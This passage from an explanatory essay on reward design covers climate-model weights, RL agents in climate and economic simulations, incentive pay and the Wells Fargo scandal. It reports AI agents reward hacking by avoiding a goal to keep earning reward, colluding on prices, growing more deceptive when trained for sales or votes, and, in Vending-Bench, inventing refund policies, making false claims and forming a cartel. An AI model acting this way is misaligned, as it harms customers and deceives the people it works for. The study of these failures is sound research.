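Nordhaus also built RICE, a version of DICE that divides the world into regions. If the utility formula makes a dollar worth eight times as much to a person in a poor region as to one in a rich region, W rises whenever a dollar moves from rich to poor. The highest-scoring policy would therefore include enormous income transfers, whatever happened to the climate.

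Modellers usually prevent this with Negishi weights. They multiply each region's utility by a weight that is larger for richer regions, chosen so that an extra dollar adds the same amount to W everywhere. In the example, each rich person gets eight times the weight of each poor person, which cancels the difference in what a dollar does for them, so moving money between regions does not raise W. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes this as freezing the current distribution of income between regions, and says that most people who use the models have hardly heard of it.

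Suppose a policy costs a rich region $2 billion and prevents $1 billion of damage in a poor one. If everyone's utility has equal weight, the poor region's gain raises W as much as an $8 billion gain in the rich region would, so the policy raises W overall. With Negishi weights, a dollar counts the same in both regions, so the policy lowers W.

Defenders of the weights can say that they keep climate policy separate from the question of redistributing world income. Rich countries have not agreed to equalise world incomes, and a climate model that assumed they would might give useless advice about carbon prices. But Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on Stanton's paper, objects that a government can weigh everyone's well-being equally even if large transfers will never happen. It describes Negishi weighting as multiplying a policy's effect on each person's utility by that person's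 wealth. The absence of transfers may strengthen the case for equal weights, because a poor region that will receive no compensation has a greater need for protection from climate damage.

*Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) argues that different legal starting points, from a right to pollute to a right to live without pollution, justify different weights. Negishi weights do separate climate change from global inequality, but this does not single out one efficient outcome, because climate change and climate policy themselves make some regions richer and others poorer. Choosing the weights therefore still requires deciding who owes what to whom.

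*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) remarks that economists have studied regional weights comparatively little, although they have closely studied discounting, which is also a system of weights. An RL agent trained on the standard regional objective would take on both sets of weights, though neither would appear in a request to "limit warming at least cost".

### Two rewards for a simple world

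Researchers have trained RL agents on climate objectives only in simulations, and the first of these were very simple. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues used a model called AYS, which represents the world with three numbers. A is the excess carbon in the atmosphere, Y is economic output and S is the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. Each year the agent could slow economic growth, make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, do both or do nothing. If it did nothing, the world moved towards a stagnant, fossil-fuelled economy.

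The researchers required excess carbon to stay below 345 billion tonnes and output to stay above $40 trillion a year. They then compared two rewards. The "survival" reward gave 1 for every step within both limits and 0 otherwise. The "boundary distance" reward increased with the world's distance from the limits.

With the distance reward, a fully trained agent always steered towards an economy with no excess carbon and ever-growing output. With the survival reward, it sometimes did this and sometimes settled into a fossil-fuel economy just inside the limits. From there it could never reach the green economy and had to keep intervening indefinitely to avoid crossing a limit. Both futures received the maximum survival reward. Most people would strongly prefer one to the other, but the designers had not included that preference in the reward.

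By searching, Strnad and colleagues' agent also found safe paths that an earlier mathematical analysis had judged impossible. It typically began by both slowing growth and promoting renewables, then relied on renewables alone. In a second, larger model, partly trained agents often did nothing between years 20 and 60 and crossed the carbon limit after year 100. They learned to act early only after many more attempts, which were practical because a simulated century takes moments.

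### Several agents and one atmosphere

Strnad and colleagues' agent governed the whole world. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) put several agents in the AYS model, each with its own economy and energy knowledge but sharing one atmosphere. When every agent was rewarded for staying far from the limits, groups of six or eight with identical starting points reached the green future in about 90 per cent of test runs, and groups with different starting points did slightly better.

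When the researchers then changed one of two agents' rewards to economic output alone, the success rate fell to 7 per cent. That agent promoted renewables, since climate damage would have reduced its output, but it consistently avoided slowing its growth. Strnad and colleagues had found that the world needed both measures at the start, which probably explains why promoting renewables was not enough.

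The 7 per cent figure is partly due to the training method. Each agent learned as if the others were part of its surroundings, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest that agents able to anticipate or influence one another might do better. The result shows that one party with a narrower objective can defeat a shared plan, but it is not an estimate of how often this would happen between countries.

Changing the agents' circumstances could do similar harm even when the reward stayed the same. In one set of runs, both agents had the distance reward, but climate damage hurt one economy less than the other. The better-protected agent earned more, and the pair reached the green future less often. One agent behaved much like an agent rewarded for output. Countries with the same reward function still have different interests if some of them will suffer less from climate damage.

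Rudd-Jones and colleagues also found a clear case of reward hacking. An episode and its rewards ended when the world reached the green future, so without discounting, agents with the distance reward could earn more by never reaching it. They did this in some runs against an agent rewarded for increasing atmospheric carbon, slowing that agent's progress while they kept collecting rewards. The researchers introduced discounting to remove this incentive, whereas in DICE the discount factor reflects a contested judgment about future generations.

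### Rewards for separate countries

AYS has no trade, treaties or realistic regions. In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022) added trade and treaties to Nordhaus's regional model and called the result RICE-N. Each region's agent chooses how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to trade and which tariffs to charge. The agent's reward is the utility that the region's people get from consuming domestic and imported goods.

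This reward makes cutting emissions unattractive. Suppose there are 12 equal regions, and a cut that costs one region $1 billion prevents $6 billion of damage worldwide. The region avoids only $0.5 billion of damage itself, so its reward falls. If all 12 made the cut, each would pay $1 billion and avoid $6 billion of damage. So even if every region pursues its own reward competently, all of them can end up worse off than if they had all made the cut.

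Zhang and colleagues left this reward in place and invited other researchers to design better rules for negotiation. In the basic version, a region that agrees to cut emissions by at least 20 per cent cannot cut less. The researchers admit that this is unrealistic, because no world authority could enforce it. They also allow agreements that regions can break, leaving the others to notice and retaliate. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, value the simulator but argue that it needs significant changes, such as adding social factors and groups other than governments, before it can represent real negotiations.

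*Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another reward of this kind. Each country's reward is minus the total of its climate damage, the cost of its climate policies and what it spends on protecting itself. Protection, such as a sea wall, reduces only that country's damage, while lower emissions help everyone. A country can thus improve its score by adapting to warming instead of preventing it. The simulation runs from 2016 to 2050 and then projects the climate for another 15 years. Damage after 2065 does not count toward the score, so the cutoff in effect discounts the distant future far more heavily than any rate Nordhaus proposed.

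### Temperature against output

*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of how changing a reward changes policy. Its model, JUSTICE, combines the economics of a 57-region successor to RICE with a climate model that the UN's climate panel also uses. Twelve agents each control a group of countries and set a savings rate and an emissions cut every year from 2015 to 2300. They all receive the same two rewards, one for low global temperature and one for high global output after subtracting climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions.

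Biswas and colleagues trained agents under 100 different weightings of the two rewards and kept 22 policies that offered the best available trade-offs. They examined one that favoured the climate, one that favoured output and one compromise. The climate policy had the lowest output at first, but its economy grew faster after 2150 as damage fell. Under the compromise policy, the world warmed by about 3.5 degrees by 2300.

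The weights also affected how evenly emissions were divided among regions. Biswas and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when all regions emit the same amount and 1 when one region emits everything. The compromise policy had the lowest inequality on average. They suggest that emissions were less equal under the climate policy because it may have required developing countries to limit emissions they needed for growth, and under the output policy because rich, high-emitting countries emitted more. Neither reward included a term for equality, so these differences were side effects of how the designers weighed temperature against output.

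A low Gini index for emissions does not mean that people are equally well off. This version of the index counts every region once, whatever its population, and equal emissions could leave a populous region with very little energy per person. Biswas and colleagues say that fair policies would need separate equity objectives. They also acknowledge that real countries would not share one reward and that the immediate, drastic cuts in their results are infeasible.

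The temperature reward is 1/T, where T is warming in degrees. Going from 1 to 2 degrees lowers this reward by 0.5, while going from 3 to 4 degrees lowers it by only 0.083, one sixth as much. Under the damage formula in DICE, by contrast, the later degree destroys more than twice as much output as the earlier one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the JUSTICE reward as the negative of temperature, which would make every degree count equally. All three formulas score a cooler world higher, but an agent trading off warming against output could choose different policies under each.

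### What a simulated climate can test

Simulations are well suited to finding faults in a reward. The survival reward would fail to distinguish the two futures in AYS whether the carbon limit was 345 or 300 billion tonnes. If an agent gains by never reaching its goal, the reward contains a mistake, however crude the simulated climate. Designers can also change one weight, keep every equation the same and see which regions gain.

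Using a simulation to decide which policy is best for the real world is much harder, because the answer depends on how much harm warming does. Barrage and Nordhaus call damage one of the thorniest issues in the field. Their damage estimate is almost twice that of the 2016 version of DICE. When they tried an estimate from other economists, in which 3 degrees of warming costs 9 per cent of output instead of 3.1 per cent, the social cost of carbon under the best policy rose from $50 to $124 and the 2-degree target passed the cost–benefit test.

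Agreement between models can hide this uncertainty. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, DICE gives a social cost of carbon of $176, and *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* gives a similar average of $185 from a different model. But the $185 estimate has a 90 per cent range of $44 to $413, which an agent trained only on the average would ignore.

The damage studies behind DICE also generally leave out biodiversity loss, social unrest and ocean acidification, which is the problem in Russell's example. Barrage and Nordhaus add half a per cent of output to their damage estimate at 3 degrees of warming as a rough allowance for missing effects.

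They also warn that the formula is suited only to warming of up to about 4 degrees. At 6 degrees it gives a loss of 12.5 per cent of output, with very little evidence to support that figure. If output had grown several times over, the average person would still be much richer than today despite that loss. An agent that explored such a future in training would receive a reward based on that figure, and would learn from it as readily as from the figures for 2 or 3 degrees.

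## How can profit or share price rise while people are left worse off?

Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards also includes profit and stocks. Most of the evidence about these targets comes from human managers and employees, because AI agents that run businesses are still new.

A "successful firm" can mean several things. Accounting profit is revenue minus costs over a period such as a quarter, calculated under accounting rules. Share price is what investors will pay for a share today, which depends on the profits they expect. Long-run value is the firm's actual future profits, discounted to the present, which nobody can observe in advance. Shareholder welfare is how well off the owners are, including in the things they care about besides money. The welfare of everyone affected also includes that of workers, customers and neighbours.

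Any of these can improve while another gets worse. A firm's share price can fall after it reports record profit, because investors had expected even more. Profit can rise while long-run value falls, as when the workshop agent keeps running its worn machine. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) point out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that most accounting systems write down an asset on a fixed schedule based on its original cost, so the accounts may not show the neglect.

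A company's share price can exceed its long-run value while investors are unaware of bad news. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo had opened accounts without customers' consent for years before the public learned in 2016 how many there were. The bank's shares then lost about $7.8 billion in value, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the bank.

Higher firm value can also leave shareholders worse off. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, give the example of a General Motors shareholder who also works there and may prefer higher wages to higher profit. And shareholders can gain at other people's expense. Investors who own shares in several competing airlines earn more in total if the airlines compete less. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, cite an estimate by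 Azar and colleagues that US domestic air tickets cost 3 to 7 per cent more than they would if airlines had no shareholders in common. Dennis and colleagues dispute this and attribute the pattern to differences in the airlines' market shares.

### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why paying for a measurable part of a job can damage the rest of it. Their example is the argument over paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

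In the model, a principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, such as a teacher or a salesperson. The agent puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The principal gets a benefit B(t₁, t₂), while the agent bears a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), such as fatigue. The principal cannot see effort directly. For the first task there is a measurement x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and for the second there is none. The principal pays a wage

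w = αx + β

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of measured performance.

The agent adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it pays. Raising α therefore draws more effort into the first task. If both tasks use the same time and energy, this makes the second more tiring, and the agent does less of it. Let k be the amount of effort the second task loses for each unit the first one gains. The best bonus is then

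α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²m)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task. The denominator allows for risk. It grows with the agent's dislike of risk (r), the variance of the measurement error (σ²) and the rate at which extra effort on the first task becomes costly (m). If the measurement is perfect, σ² is zero and the best bonus is simply B₁ − kB₂. The principal should pay less than the measured work is worth, because some of that work comes at the expense of the other task.

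Suppose a bank employee divides the day between selling accounts and helping existing customers. The employee is happy to do four hours of each, and any other combination has a cost in strain. If s is the hours of selling and v the hours of service, let the cost in dollars be

C = 5[(s − 4)² + (v − 4)² + (s − 4)(v − 4)].

With this formula, every extra hour of selling displaces half an hour of service, so k = ½. An hour of selling is worth $30 to the bank, which measures it perfectly. The last two columns of the table show the total value of the day's work minus the employee's strain, first with service worth $30 an hour and then $60.

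| Commission per hour of selling | Hours selling | Hours of service | Net value, service worth $30 | Net value, service worth $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | $240 | $360 |
| $15 | 6 | 3 | $255 | $345 |
| $30 | 8 | 2 | $240 | $300 |

A $30 commission pays the employee the full value of each hour of selling, but when service is worth $30 an hour, it does no better than no commission. A manager who looked only at effort or sales would still think it a success, because the employee works two hours longer than under a flat salary. The best commission in this case is 30 − ½ × 30 = $15. If service is worth $60 an hour, the best commission is zero, even though selling is useful and the bank measures it without error.

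Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more extreme case. A homeowner wants a builder to finish on time and to be careful and courteous, but only timeliness is easy to measure. If the job is worthless without care, and the builder can switch effort freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time draws all the effort away from care. A fixed fee is then best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

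Tasks can also support each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher ones, k is negative and the best bonus rises. The model therefore counts against strong rewards only where measured and unmeasured work compete.

Employers can also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives for the first worker only. Ownership can help too, because someone who owns a business bears the loss if its reputation declines. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits their model, though franchisees and managers may differ in other ways.

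The case for a flat salary depends on people doing some useful work without a bonus. The employee in the example spends four hours selling and four on service without any commission. An RL agent trained from scratch doesn't start with any such useful behavior. If its reward never varies, it learns nothing, and if only selling is rewarded, it has no incentive to provide service. Weak incentives might be more useful for a language model that already has good habits from earlier training, because a weak reward could leave those habits intact.

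### Executives and earnings targets

Senior managers face a similar choice between this quarter's earnings and investments that pay off later. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). Of these, 78 per cent said they would give up economic value to keep earnings steady from one period to the next.

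The survey also asked executives what their company might do, within accounting rules, if near the end of a quarter it seemed likely to miss its earnings target.

| Action | Executives who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% |
| Record revenue this quarter instead of next, if the rules allow either | 40.4% |
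| Offer customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39.1% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% |

Executives were much more willing to change what the firm did than how it kept its accounts. Graham and colleagues suggest that accounting adjustments carried a stigma after the fraud at the energy company Enron. Tighter accounting rules may therefore have made reported profit more accurate while pushing managers towards cuts that do more damage.

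Executives cited credibility with investors (86 per cent) and management's reputation (77 per cent) as reasons to meet targets more often than they cited employees' bonuses (40 per cent). One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." A firm that abolished bonuses could therefore leave much of the pressure to meet targets in place.

Many executives thought cutting research was a lesser evil than missing an earnings target. They said that missing by a cent or two per share could cause a severe fall in the share price, because investors assumed that any healthy firm could find the money. If they were right, cutting research may be a sensible response, even though the firm and its investors would do better if investors stopped reacting this way.

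The survey records what executives said they would do, and only about one in ten of those invited replied. Cutting advertising also does not always destroy value. But executives had little reason to invent a habit that reflects badly on them, so the finding that many would accept some loss is fairly convincing, though the size of that loss is less certain. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) claim in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* that firms trying to hit earnings targets destroyed more value than recent high-profile frauds had, which is a lot to conclude from a survey of intentions.

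### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's sales targets led to fraud. The bank's strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. From at least 2000 until 2016 it published a "cross-sell metric", the number of accounts and products per household, and presented the metric's growth to investors as proof that the strategy worked. It said it sold customers only what they needed.

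In its settlement with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that its branches worked quite differently. Managers raised sales goals nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, people in various parts of the bank thought the goals were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted. Employees who fell short feared bad reviews or dismissal.

Thousands of employees responded by cheating, which staff called "gaming". They forged signatures and opened accounts in customers' names. The bank added conditions that made the count look more like a measure of real use, but employees faked that use too. When the bank gave credit only for accounts that contained money, they moved customers' money into the new accounts without asking. When it rewarded online banking profiles, which required an active debit card, they made up PINs for cards that customers had not requested.

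Some employees also changed customers' phone numbers or email addresses so that the bank could not reach them with satisfaction surveys. Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task example covers the neglect of unmeasured work, but these employees were also corrupting a separate measure.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced the first penalties in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016). Wells Fargo's own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card accounts that customers may not have authorised. The CFPB adds in its order that roughly 85,000 of the deposit accounts had incurred about $2 million in fees, or some $24 each, so most of the suspect deposit accounts brought the bank no fees. The practice greatly increased the number of products but hardly increased revenue. It also damaged some customers' credit ratings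 and exposed their personal information to misuse.

The published metric also became misleading. In 2013 it rose by 0.11 products per household, and the bank announced a record. According to the Department of Justice, 0.04 of the 0.11 came from adding a type of money-transfer account to the count, and the rest from products inactive for at least a year. The bank later developed a measure of products that customers used, but never published it, partly because executives feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

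Between 2011 and 2016 the bank dismissed more than 5,300 employees, nearly all of them in branches, for breaching sales ethics. Senior leaders of the retail bank had known about the problem for years and blamed individual misconduct when they reported to the board. The bank ended product sales goals for retail employees in 2016 and in 2020 paid $3 billion to settle the federal investigations.

This scandal counts against sales targets but not against long-run value as an objective, since the cheating eventually cost shareholders far more than it earned. But the cheating began by 2002, and most of the cost arrived after September 2016. An agent rewarded each quarter on profit or share price would have received very little warning in between, and with ordinary discounting, a penalty 14 years away would have had little effect on what it learned.

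### Whose goal should a firm pursue?

Even a perfect measure of long-run value would not settle whether a firm should maximise it. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for profit in a 1970 magazine article, which Hart and Zingales quote. Friedman argued that executives are employees of the shareholders and should run the business as the shareholders wish, which generally means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". If shareholders want to support a good cause, he argued, the firm can pay them its profits and they can each donate as they choose. He saw dealing with wider harms as the government's job.

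This argument is strong for charity, because a shareholder can donate as effectively as the firm can. Hart and Zingales object that most harm can't be separated from the business in this way. Suppose a firm can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. Choosing the dirty method raises profit by $50 but lowers the total for everyone from $100 to $90. Shareholders who received the extra $50 could not afford to repair $60 of damage, and often nobody could repair it at any price. They mention the plastic waste that the chemical company DuPont releases, which individual shareholders would find extremely expensive to collect once it is in the environment.

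If a government taxed the firm $60 for the pollution, the dirty method would earn only $90, and the firm would choose the clean one even if it cared only about profit. Hart and Zingales accept that maximising market value works well when firms pay for all the harm they do. Friedman's position therefore depends on good laws. This is a serious weakness in the case of climate change, which no single government can regulate. Firms also spend money to influence the laws.

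Hart and Zingales propose that firms should maximise shareholder welfare, and that shareholders should vote on important policies. In their model, each shareholder gives the harm to others a weight λ between 0, for someone who cares only about money, and 1, for someone who counts a dollar of harm to others as fully as a dollar of profit. A shareholder votes for the clean method if

100 > 150 − 60λ

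which requires λ to be above 5/6. Shareholders thus have to be quite unselfish to vote for the better outcome, even though the pollution costs more than it earns.

Share price can override these preferences. If the firm is expected to stay clean, its shares are worth $100 in total. A buyer who cares only about money can offer $120, switch to the dirty method and make $30, because the dirty firm is worth $150. Each small shareholder accepts because one refusal would almost certainly change nothing, although a majority might have voted against the sale. Nobody has the opposite incentive, since buying the dirty firm for $150 and cleaning it up would lose $50. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". They add that American court rulings and takeover defences have made such purchases much harder, which has reduced the danger.

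Shareholders sometimes press for wider aims. In 2021, 81 per cent of DuPont's shareholders backed a proposal for the company to disclose how much plastic it releases, and 64 per cent of ExxonMobil's backed one for it to disclose whether its lobbying fits international climate goals. But an investor interested only in money might also want these disclosures, so the votes don't show that most shareholders would give up a third of their profit, as the clean method in the example requires.

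Voting also excludes people who own no shares, and it gives someone who owns a thousand shares a thousand times as many votes as someone who owns one. The people the pollution harms count only as far as shareholders care about them. This is a reason to go further and ask firms to serve all their stakeholders, the people with an interest in what a firm does.

The economist Michael Jensen opposed that step in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). He argued that a manager told to maximise several things at once has no objective. If closing a factory would help customers and hurt workers, a manager told to serve both has no way to decide. The manager can then justify almost any decision, including a self-serving one, and nobody can hold the manager to account. Jensen recommended long-run market value as the single criterion, but recognised monopoly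 and pollution as exceptions that governments should deal with.

Jensen was right that a list of goals can't settle a decision without a rule for trading them off against each other, but this doesn't show that the rule has to be market value. Profit minus $1 for every dollar of pollution damage is also a single objective, and it favours the clean method. The case for market value therefore has to rest on practical problems with the alternatives, such as that damage is hard to measure or that managers could easily abuse a vaguer goal.

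In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue that corporate leaders whose pay and jobs depend on shareholders have little reason to sacrifice profit for anyone else. In 2019, 181 members of the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, signed a statement committing their companies to all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies who had approved it, and 47 of the 48 that replied said the board of directors had not. They argue that the chief executives would have sought approval for a real change in the firm's purpose.

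The missing approvals are only indirect evidence, because some chief executives may have thought the statement described what their firms already did. The point about incentives is stronger, but it applies less to an AI agent than to a manager. A designer can include workers' or neighbours' welfare in the reward, and the agent then has as much reason to raise that part of its score as any other. The designer still has to find a number that represents that welfare, which is difficult.

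### When agencies score the wider goal

Investors already buy such numbers from rating agencies, which score firms on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ratings of six leading agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The same firm could therefore get a good rating from one agency and a mediocre rating from another.

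Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon separated the disagreement into three parts. Differences in measurement, where agencies judge the same quality by different indicators, accounted for 56 per cent. For example, one agency might judge a firm's treatment of workers by how many leave, while another counts lawsuits over working conditions. Differences in scope accounted for 38 per cent, since some agencies include matters such as lobbying that others leave out. The remaining 6 per cent came from differences in the weights given to each category.

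Agreeing on how much workers matter compared with the climate would therefore have removed very little of the disagreement. Better data might remove more, but deciding what to measure still takes some judgment, because staff turnover and lawsuits reflect different parts of a worker's experience. Even if the agencies agreed, their ratings could be wrong, because they could all be relying on the same poor indicator.

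These choices would matter more if an agent received a rating as its reward. An agent scored on staff turnover could raise pay or make workers sign contracts that penalise them for leaving. One scored on lawsuits could make the workplace safer or require workers to give up their right to sue.

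## What have AI agents done when profit was the goal?

Researchers have given AI agents the goal of profit in two ways. Some have trained an agent with profit or sales as its reward, while others have told an already trained language model to make money. Because a reward and an instruction work differently, results from one kind of experiment may not hold for the other.

### Sellers that learned not to compete

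In the best-known experiment with a profit reward, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had RL agents set prices. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products, and each firm's agent sets a new price every period. Each agent sees both firms' previous prices, and its reward is its own firm's profit. The agents cannot send each other messages.

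A formula stands in for the customers. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + 1]

units, where a is the product's appeal and μ measures how strongly customers prefer one firm's version to the other's. The 1 represents people who buy nothing. With a = 2, μ = 0.25 and a cost of 1 per unit, the firms earn the following profits per period.

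| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

At a price of 1.47, neither firm can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive outcome. At 1.92, the two firms together earn as much as a monopolist that owned both, and customers pay about 30 per cent more. Either firm could then take sales from the other by cutting its price to 1.66, and this temptation normally keeps prices down.

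Retaliation weakens the temptation. Suppose firm 2 would respond to any cut by charging 1.47 for ever. Firm 1 would then earn 0.41 once and 0.22 in every later period, instead of 0.34 throughout. Keeping the high price is better if

0.34 / (1 − γ) > 0.41 + 0.22γ / (1 − γ)

which holds when the discount factor γ is above roughly 0.4. Calvano and colleagues used 0.95, so their agents had a good reason to keep prices high if they could learn to retaliate.

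The agents used Q-learning, a simple RL method. Each agent keeps a table with an estimated return for every price it might charge after every combination of last period's prices. After each period it updates the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate for next period)

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The agent usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, and does so less and less often as training continues.

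After hundreds of thousands of periods, the agents typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing sellers. Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to undercut the other for one period. The other agent cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both returned to high prices. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut.

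Both agents' rewards measured profit correctly. Each agent did what its owner would have wanted, but this harmed the customers, whose interests neither reward included.

Firms may not be able to use agents like these. The agents begin by setting prices at random, and a shop could not afford hundreds of thousands of bad prices while its agent learned. The collusion is also fragile. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites earlier work in which Q-learning agents stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each had fitted its policy to the partner it trained with.

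*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose if both seemed to have adopted pricing software but not if only one had. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices and could not see what the software was trained to do.

### Traders that held back

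A working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research found similar behaviour in simulated financial markets. A trader who knows something about an asset's true value can profit by trading on it, but a large order moves the price and uses up the advantage. Informed traders can earn more in total if they all hold back. The study's RL agents held back for either of two reasons, according to *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025).

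One was a threat, much like the one in the pricing experiment. The agents traded cautiously until the price moved sharply, which triggered very aggressive trading. The other was a shared mistake. An agent that lost money on an aggressive trade, perhaps through bad luck, stopped trying such trades and so never discovered that they were more profitable. Because all the agents did this, none took advantage of the others, and they all made money. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity".

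Better learning might therefore restore competition in the second case, but probably not in the first. Regulators would also struggle to tell either case from an ordinary cautious market, because they usually look for messages between traders. Itay Goldstein, one of the paper's authors, told Rogelberg that nothing in the agents' code mentions collusion.

### Language models trained to win an audience

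In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win customers, voters and readers. Two models wrote competing sales pitches for the same product, and another language model, playing the customers, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning pitches. They did the same with election campaigns and social media posts. In the results they highlight, the models became more dishonest as they became more successful.

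| What training rewarded | Change in success | Change in other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% more | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Engagement | 7.5% more | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Sales are a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense, but customers buy a product whether the claim they believe is true or false, so the reward doesn't favor true claims.

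The percentages are increases over the untrained models, so the largest may partly reflect a low starting rate. Simulated customers also can't return a disappointing product or warn their friends, and a reward that subtracted the value of returned products might have discouraged some of the false claims. The result shows that a fairly small gain in sales can come with a larger rise in deception when the reward doesn't penalize deception.

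### Twenty models and a vending machine

Most tests of how fully trained models behave when told to make a profit use Vending-Bench, a simulated business from the AI testing company Andon Labs. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and has a simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with customers. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

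Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied 20 commercially available models in this simulation, some alone and some in groups of four. The instructions were to maximize profit, and they neither encouraged nor prohibited breaking rules. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes their working paper, which is undergoing peer review. Agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation, and invented company policies to avoid processing returns. Three agents formed a price-fixing group called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member discovered another charging less than the agreed price.

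The simulation also charged agents for the text they generated, including their reasoning. Some agents weighed refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review. The designers had added the charge as a running cost, but it also gave the agents a reason to ignore customers.

Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct was "not an accident" and that agents did it to raise profits. Evidence from the same collection of Arena games supports this for the cartels but is much weaker for false statements. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another in 20 games. They classified an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, a threat, manipulation or an attempt to collude, and checked factual claims against the simulation's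 records.

By this definition, 12.6 per cent of the emails were misaligned, including some in every game. About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails were false claims and about 21 per cent involved collusion. Li and colleagues repeated the classification with two other language models as judges and got 11.5 and 10.4 per cent.

Summaries of the agent's reasoning were available for 218 of the misaligned emails. A bad intention was explicit in 33 of these summaries, mostly in cases of collusion, but in none of those for the 131 false claims. The summaries may leave out intentions, so these figures are minimums. But many false claims could be mistakes. In 137 false claims, an agent misreported a payment that it could have checked in its bank records, and in 73 per cent of those cases it had looked at the records within the previous day. Someone who relies on a false claim about a payment can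 lose money whether the claim is a lie or a mistake, but an instruction not to lie would do little to prevent mistakes.

Li and colleagues also looked for conditions that made misaligned emails more likely. An agent's odds of sending one were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same rival. The odds were 1.58 times as high when the agent was short of stock, though this link weakened under the other two judges. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, and more profitable models were no worse. If agents copy each other's misconduct, testing a model alone may miss some of what it would do in a market.

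### Claude Opus 5's record year

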